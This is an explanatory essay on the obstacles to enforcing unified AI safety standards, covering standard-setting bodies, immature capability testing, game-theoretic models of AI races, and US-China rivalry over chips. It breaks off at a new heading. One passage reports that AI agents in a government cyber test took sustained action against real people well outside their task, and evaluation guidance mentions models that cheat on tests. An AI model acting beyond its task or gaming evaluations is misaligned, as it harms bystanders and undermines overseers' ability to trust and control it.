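# Why unified technical AI safety standards are hard to enforce: institutional incentives and geopolitical rivalry

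## What a unified AI safety standard is and what enforcing it takes

A technical AI safety standard is a written specification of how a developer must test, secure or limit an AI system, precise enough that a third party can judge whether the developer has complied. It is unified if several jurisdictions accept it and apply it in the same way. Such standards usually cover frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these models, and people use them worldwide. As of December 2026, no unified standard for them exists. Companies have published safety policies, a few legislatures have passed laws and governments have signed declarations, but the texts differ and no authority applies any of them worldwide.

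Enforcing a rule means detecting breaches and penalizing those responsible. Suppose a rule requires developers to test how much a frontier model helps with cyberattacks before releasing it, and to withhold it if it scores above a set limit. People first have to agree on the wording, put it into law, and run the test. They then have to check that developers abroad are running it too, and punish those who don't.

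### The five steps

Within a country, a standards body agrees on the text of a standard through committees of engineers, company representatives and officials. In the European Union, a joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards that fill in the EU's AI Act, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains. Two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly run the international equivalent, an AI committee called SC 42. Its standards are not binding, but a country can adopt one word for word. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their capacity to set standards, counts such a copy as a national standard.

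Legislatures write safety standards into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning those that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). There is no international legislature, so countries have to sign a treaty or pass matching laws. Short of that, they issue guidance, as the Southeast Asian association ASEAN has done. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for common technical protocols beneath national laws, notes that ASEAN's guidance has no enforceable technical requirements.

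Enforcing a standard also requires someone to run the tests. Developers do much of this themselves, often with tests that outsiders can't inspect. Some governments have their own testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing can be risky enough that a tester has to pause it. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most evaluation only around the start of October. If British law had required models to pass AISI's tests before release, developers would have had to wait for weeks, or the government would have had to allow the release of untested models.

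Government testers from nine countries and the EU cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). China is not a member. The network has run three joint testing exercises. AISI's list of participants in the third, which tested AI agents, includes every member except the United States.

Verification means checking that another state is keeping an agreement, which here means checking on that state's developers. A regulator with the right powers can demand records from developers at home or send inspectors, but no government can do that to a frontier developer in a rival country. It can still test the developer's product from outside. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and measured, among other things, how often it could turn a given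 software flaw into a working attack. Such a test can show what a released model can do, but not whether Moonshot ran the required test before release or what it is keeping in-house.

A national regulator can fine a company and a court can order it to stop, but no international body can do either to an AI developer. Anterola and colleagues propose common limits for all frontier companies. They acknowledge that outsiders could audit companies against these limits now, but enforcement would have to wait for an oversight body with the power to impose consequences.

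### Where the rule is written down

The same cyber rule could sit in four kinds of document, and its force depends heavily on which.

A company's own safety policy is the weakest of them. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical and that OpenAI was releasing it that day, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what should follow, though its decision may well have been reasonable. If the example rule had been law, with its limit set at Critical, OpenAI would have had to keep the model in-house. A company can also rewrite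 its policy. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy, though it kept testing for the capability.

A voluntary standard comes from an outside body, and companies choose whether to follow it. A successful example is ISO 27001, on information security, which many firms follow because their customers ask for the certificate. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which all the frontier companies signed, are looser because each company sets its own thresholds.

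A binding regulation applies whether or not a company agrees to it, but only within the legislature's jurisdiction. It often relies on voluntary standards for the details, as the EU's AI Act does. A treaty binds states, which must then bind their own companies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to experience with the biological and chemical weapons conventions that an AI agreement could draw on.

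### Procedures are easier to agree on than limits

ISO 27001 is a standard for a management process. An auditor checks that an organisation has a system for finding and handling security risks and that it follows the system, but doesn't check the number of break-ins against a maximum. The example rule instead sets a measurable limit, which a model either meets or doesn't.

Most companies can accept a process standard without changing what they release, but a limit will eventually block some company's product. The companies' own policies fit this pattern. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in 2025 and found that all twelve had accountability mechanisms, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

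Companies that do set limits measure different things. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes a result, "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model can therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, even when both companies apply their own rules correctly.

Anterola and colleagues try to convert both into one unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

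expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. For example, if there would be 1,000 attempts a year without AI, with a 2% success rate and $1 million in harm per success, the total would be $20 million. If AI raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the total would be $60 million, and AI would account for $40 million. A further multiplier adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted users have access, and possibly higher for an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify.

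The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. For worldwide cybercrime damage, they use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their success rates and release multipliers as their own illustrative guesses, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much expected harm is acceptable, and no government or company has an answer to that question that the others accept.

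The European Commission's research centre wants the EU's drafters to write a small number of requirements that fit all AI systems, but the standards must also be concrete enough to verify. *Lost in Vagueness* calls the demand for standards that are both generic and sensitive to context "a hardly feasible ambition".

### The tests are immature, even among allies

Suppose everyone did agree on a limit. Testers would still have trouble saying which models exceed it.

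The clearest evidence is a 2026 result from AISI. Its staff gave models a set of hacking tasks and varied the budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. They measured each model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the example rule set its limit at eight hours, a developer could release such a model after testing it with the smaller budget but would have to withhold it after testing it with the larger one.

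Testers also have no obvious point at which to stop raising the budget. In an earlier study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Testers can't apply a standard correction either, because the effect of a larger budget varies by benchmark and model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised budgets well past the usual level on several benchmarks. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on a set of advanced mathematics problems, with large differences between models, and by 0.3 points on a medical benchmark.

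A model's score also depends on the prompt and on the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools and manages its steps. Published scores therefore mix "what the model can do, and what the scaffold lets it do" (*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, 2026). A unified standard could require the same prompt and scaffold for every model, but a model that responds badly to that prompt would then seem safer than it is. Letting testers tune the set-up to each model would get closer to its real ability, but two laboratories might then no longer be running the same test.

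The ten members of NAAIMES are mostly friendly governments with expert staff, and in July 2026 they finished their first joint guidance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is useful on procedure. It recommends that evaluators tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, keep full logs, and look for models that cheat. But it leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. The example rule needs an agent test and an agreed interpretation of the score to decide whether a model passes, and the guidance covers neither. Agent testing is next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members and their guests at an earlier meeting couldn't agree even on how flexible a report template should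 be.

Whoever writes a safety standard has to choose whether it covers models with their safeguards on or off, and better measurement won't settle that choice. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do, but the public gets the models with safeguards on. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra would fail the example rule therefore depends on which version the rule covers.

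### Should there be one standard at all?

Some objections to uniformity are good, and the best is that a standard could lock in a bad test. AISI spent five months building and securing its Zero Energy test and meant it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). If governments had written AISI's old budget of 2.5 million tokens into a treaty, they would now be underestimating every new model and would need each other's consent to raise the budget.

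Governments also want different things. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites this as a sign of how hard full alignment remains. NIST (2026) has promised that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in NAAIMES, as well as for good measurement.

A unified standard would also reduce experimentation. OpenAI's capability thresholds and Google DeepMind's harm threshold are competing ideas about what to limit, and nobody yet knows which works better. *Position* favours common protocols but warns that standards could entrench large firms if small ones and those in poorer countries can't afford to comply.

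The usual reply is that a common standard can be a minimum. Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as a shared floor and a shared way of measuring it, with any company free to be stricter. National laws could be stricter too. This answers the concern about experimentation fairly well, since companies can try what they like above the floor. It is a weaker answer to differences in values, because a government that thinks the floor is too high gains nothing from being allowed to exceed it.

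Lock-in is harder to avoid, because a standard that sets a minimum needs a test as much as one that sets a maximum. One way to avoid it is to require testers to keep raising the token budget until a model's results stop improving, instead of fixing the budget in the standard. AISI is developing such a measure, which it calls a minimum informative budget. But in the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the results of all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving when the budget ran out at 50 million tokens.

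## Why competitors cut safety even when all would gain from a common standard

Suppose testers agreed on a limit for dangerous AI capabilities and found a reliable way to measure them. A developer that kept to the limit would still spend time and money that a rival could use to move faster. All the developers might prefer that everyone follow the standard, yet each might still break it. Researchers usually study this problem with game theory, which works out what each party will choose given what the others are likely to choose. Much of the work on AI builds on a short 2013 paper.

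### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

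A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0, it doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

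s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as more teams join. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would choose complete safety, but five would choose s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Safety also falls when μ is small, because a team can then overtake more capable rivals by taking risks.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result with a different model. In it, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human intellectual work. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

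### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

In the 2013 paper's model, the race surprisingly becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

A team that discovers it is weak has more reason to take risks. If capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster, so the weaker team will drop all its precautions if that would let it win. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no greater than its lead. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses s = 0.1, and the race ends in disaster 90% of the time.

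Public knowledge can, however, be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ = 1, but lowers it from about 2% to 0.5% if μ = 6.

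The result about information also depends on an assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the outcome depends on a state's lead in score and on the decisiveness of the race, m:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The parameter m sets how much a lead counts relative to luck. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high m the smallest lead wins, as in the 2013 model. In a case with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information, meaning that rivals know each other's capabilities, is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more than that, public information is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less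 and states that learn they are close don't gain much by cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their model, and they admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, so the example is a weak test of the model.

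*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the prediction that weak competitors take the biggest risks, although people playing a simplified game may not behave like governments.

### A two-state example

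Suppose two states have a common safety standard, and each must decide whether to comply or cut safety. The numbers here are only illustrative. As before, a state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The winner causes a disaster 5% of the time if it complied and 20% of the time if it cut safety. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts safety, it wins 80% of the time.

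A lone cutter wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Its rival wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, which is worth 1 − e to the cutter. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.64 + 0.19(1 − e), or 0.83 − 0.19e. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Payoff to | Formula | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, if both comply | 0.95 − 0.475e | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
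| A lone cutter | 0.83 − 0.19e | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| A lone complier | 0.83 − 0.64e | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Each state, if both cut | 0.80 − 0.40e | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Both states always do better if both comply than if both cut. Whether they will comply depends on enmity.

When e is below about 0.125, a state does best by complying whatever the other does. Between about 0.125 and about 0.42, it does best by complying if the other complies and cutting safety if the other cuts it. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he thinks the others won't stay. Above about 0.42, each state does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At e = 0.6, both states cut safety and get 0.56 each, though each would get 0.67 if both complied.

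In a stag hunt, each state will comply if it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by cutting safety even when it has that confidence, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race is probably a stag hunt, not the prisoner's dilemma that people often describe when they say a slowdown is impossible. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, or pauses. If one side pauses, the other is certain to win the race by building, but may cause a disaster. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, pausing too is better once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is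 99 times as bad.

The harm a state would suffer from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that has paused. It does matter in the two-state example, where the race continues even if both states comply. A safety standard that lets the race continue can therefore be harder to sustain than a full pause.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race as what they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that if those assumptions hold, a race would be extremely dangerous, because it could lead to a war between great powers or to losing control of the AI.

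Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A chief executive risks little by saying this, so it is only weak evidence of what either would do.

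The stag hunt argument depends on what leaders believe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can develop AGI at a normal or accelerated pace. In the model, countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. If the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate. One commenter on the essay pointed out that superintelligence might save leaders from dying of old age, which would make winning worth much more to them. A government that thinks disaster is very unlikely, or victory immensely valuable, could be in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

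### The security dilemma and relative gains

Even in a stag hunt, two states that both want to comply can end up cutting safety because each doubts the other. In the two-state example, a state at e = 0.2 should comply if it thinks there is at least a 22% chance that the other will. That threshold rises to 55% at e = 0.3 and 92% at e = 0.4, so a small doubt can lead bitter rivals to cut safety.

The general problem is the security dilemma, in which a state's attempt to make itself more secure makes its rival feel less secure, and the rival responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that this is especially likely when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. A state that cuts safety out of fear looks much the same from abroad as one that cuts safety to dominate. In a capability race, each side speeds up because it fears the other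 will get ahead, which makes the other more fearful.

States may also care about relative gains, or how much more they get than their rivals. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this with a rivalry coefficient, ψ:

a state's security = its own AI capability − ψ × its rival's AI capability

Suppose an agreement would raise a state's own capability by 3 units and its rival's by 4. The state's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 0.5, the state gains 1 unit of security, but if ψ is 1, it loses 1 and should refuse. Catalini and colleagues also assume that alignment, meaning work to make AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. They conclude that rival states will reduce alignment to the lowest level they can tolerate, and call this a prisoner's dilemma.

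The formula describes rivalry well, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. Because it leaves out disasters, a state that followed it would cut safety even at ψ = 0 to raise its own capability. If ψ is below 1, two equal states that sped up by the same amount would both gain security. A prisoner's dilemma requires either that ψ be above 1 or that the states care about the harm from misaligned AI, which would also give them a reason to keep some safety.

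### Does safety always cost speed?

All these models assume that taking precautions slows a competitor down, and the result of the two-state example depends heavily on how much. If a state that cut safety alone won 60% of the time instead of 80%, complying would be each state's best choice, whatever the other did, for any e up to 0.75, and the prisoner's dilemma would appear only above about 0.95. Standards that slow developers only slightly are therefore much easier to sustain.

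Safety can also help a developer sell its product. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose in each of many rounds whether to pay for precautions. A team that doesn't may be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. If the two-state example had the same rule, an 8% chance of being found out would be enough at e = 0.6 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which complying is the best response to a rival that complies. At e = 1, the chance would have to be about 26%.

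Catalini and colleagues make a similar point about companies, despite their assumption about states. They argue that as AI output becomes cheap, the ability to verify it becomes a company's main competitive advantage. I expect this advantage to matter most where customers see failures quickly, and less for a military system that has no outside customers or a rare danger that buyers can't test for.

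Speed also creates a risk that the two-state example leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. A race could therefore raise the chance of disaster even for a state that complies.

### One winner, and states as single actors

The example has one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If several states could succeed, coming second would matter less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this by varying the winner's advantage from nothing to winner-takes-all. In the two-state example, a smaller advantage means a lower e, which makes compliance easier.

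States might be able to lower e on purpose. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, since each side has something to lose by leaving.

But when more than one developer has powerful AI, disaster can come from any of them. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both states chose less safety. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but those precautions now remove only part of the danger. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities and e = 1, dividing responsibility for safety equally can halve the level of safety each state chooses.

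The example also treats each state as a single decision-maker, as does Abraham and colleagues' model, in which governments guide development and can always speed it up by taking resources away from reducing risk. Abraham and colleagues recognise that states, companies and researchers are running several overlapping races. A government might want to comply but be unable to make its companies do so. But it can also fine its companies for cutting safety, which might solve the problem among companies even if the problem between states remains.

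### What happens if the game repeats

A state that expects to face the same rival again has another reason to comply. Suppose the two states play the example at e = 0.6 with each new generation of models, and each complies until the other cuts, then cuts forever. Cutting gains a state about 0.05 once and loses it about 0.1 in every later round. Complying is better if the state gives each round at least about a third of the weight of the one before. If it could hide its cutting for two rounds, the figure would be about 57%. (If a disaster ended the game, complying would be worthwhile at lower weights still.)

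The threat of retaliation can keep competitors to a common standard only if they expect further rounds of competition. A state that thinks the first victory will be permanent expects none, so the threat does not deter it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to advance their capability, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

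Whether the firms race depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters strike if they do. Firms race when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). When it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium for the two firms, but pacing is, meaning that neither firm goes further ahead of safety. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, either outcome is possible, and both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing.

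Cooperation is harder when firms can keep new models secret for a while. The longer a rival takes to find out, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short. When the hazard is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay.

More information therefore helps here, because firms learn what their rivals have done and can respond to it. It does harm in the 2013 model, where teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice. An agreement needs information about what rivals have done, but inspectors who check for compliance may also discover how capable a rival is.

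Even information about a rival's conduct can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop racing permanently but aren't sure their rival is rational enough to do the same. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or never stop. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can at first make this worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

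## How far the United States and China are racing

In the two-state example, a state cuts back on safety if it cares enough about losing or doubts that its rival will comply. Whether this example fits the United States and China depends on how close they are in AI development and whether they are pursuing the same goal.

### Measuring the gap

America's clearest lead is in computing power. In 2025 the United States housed 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

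These figures cover only clusters that researchers know about, and they count chips by location, regardless of who uses them. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, the chips there count towards the rest of the world. The figures may miss clusters of smuggled chips entirely. They also don't separate training from everyday use, such as answering users' questions.

China is closer to the United States in the number of notable models than in computing power. The UN panel counts 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 American and 30 Chinese. Both counts give about five American models for every three Chinese ones, although the United States had five times China's known computing power. Chinese developers may narrow the gap by training more efficiently or renting chips abroad,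 but a model can also be notable without being near the frontier.

The gap between the best models matters most in a race. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but any precise figure depends on the tests, and scores shift with the token budget and the scaffold. Outsiders can also compare only released models, which companies may have weakened on purpose. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. The released model therefore understates what Moonshot can build, and an estimate based on the previous model would have been badly out of date.

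Private investment in AI is also far higher in the United States. This is a reasonable measure, since companies produced 91% of 2025's notable models, but it excludes government funding and what firms such as Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own revenue.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead, because AI capability is harder to measure than missiles and planes are to count. The United States rushed to build missiles in the 1950s because it wrongly believed it was behind, and overestimating Chinese AI could lead it to rush AI development in the same way.

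### What a lead is worth

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said that an American lead is the best protection against the dangers of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in detail in 2024. He argued that a country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead to do more safety work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The 2013 racing model partly supports this, since a bigger lead in the model allows more precautions.

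Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China letting the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want such a regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. President Trump's own summary is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even if everything went to plan, an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

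The last two objections seem strongest to me. A country that is ahead can slow down for safety without falling behind, but its government won't do so if it values the lead for its own sake.

Rendall and colleagues argue instead that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race. Either country could lose. A race could also start a war, because a state that fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may strike first, and because Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. And the winner might lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of a first strike may be low for now, since leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't go to war over it. The same disbelief would make leaders less willing to give anything up for safety.

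For this reason they put some hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if the two governments never agree on limits. Whoever developed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. Joint research is a much smaller step than a unified standard, because neither side would have to hold back a model.

### Does China want superintelligence first?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, doubts that there is a two-sided race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he describes the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is only about superintelligence, and China could still be competing hard to sell AI and to use it in its factories and its army without trying to reach superintelligence first.

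Some Americans in government and industry promote the idea that the United States is racing China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in exaggerating the threat. The claim could still be true, so it has to be tested against what China does.

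On paper, the Chinese government takes AI safety seriously. Since 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment before releasing many chatbots to the public, although much of that assessment concerns political content. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, describes several steps from autumn 2026 that deal with the dangers that worry Western researchers. The AI regulator warned about loss of control and about the combination of AI and biology. A national standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. ByteDance set up a safety department, and the developer of GLM-5.3 released the model in stages.

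This is weak evidence against a race, since American companies also have safety departments and written policies but still race. It is also unclear whether the safety work has kept up with the models. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

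The actions of Chinese companies and officials on models and chips are more informative. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which American rivals can download and study. This makes little sense as a way to seek a decisive advantage over the United States. Beijing has also limited imports of American chips that Washington was willing to license, in order to favour Chinese ones. If the Chinese government thought superintelligence was close and that coming second would be a disaster, it would presumably take every chip it could get.

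There is some evidence that China is racing. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the country's main AI conference for the first time. New Chinese export controls on AI, which Concordia AI analysed in October, suggest that Beijing now sees some of the technology as worth keeping at home, though Concordia AI doesn't expect the controls to end open-weight releases. Rationing foreign chips could also be part of a long race, in which a country accepts slower progress now so that nobody can cut off its supply later. A secret programme, if there were one, wouldn't appear in policy documents.

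Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up fairly well for the Chinese government but less well for Chinese companies, which want far more computing power than they have. This may change, as Rendall and colleagues warn that China could start racing because it believes the United States is. For now, the government's stance improves the prospects for a common standard, since a state that doesn't see second place as ruinous has less reason to cut back on safety.

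### What US export controls cover

Export controls are government limits on selling goods, software or services to foreign buyers. The United States can use them on AI chips because the supply chain depends on very few companies. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, several steps each have a single company with at least 80% of the world market. Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in Europe builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

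President Biden restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, fearing that they would strengthen its army and erode the American lead. President Trump has since tightened and loosened the limits several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit within the existing limits for China. It lifted the ban three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, and a January 2026 rule let officials consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced still, remain off limits.

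From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports these figures from a congressional committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

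Far fewer chips arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the committee that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s. Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them to China. Reluctance in Washington doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, since three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

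Beijing was a large part of the reason. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let H200 chips in case by case while Chinese chips took over the market. The US allowed companies to buy up to about 100,000 H200s each, but they had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

### Rented and smuggled chips

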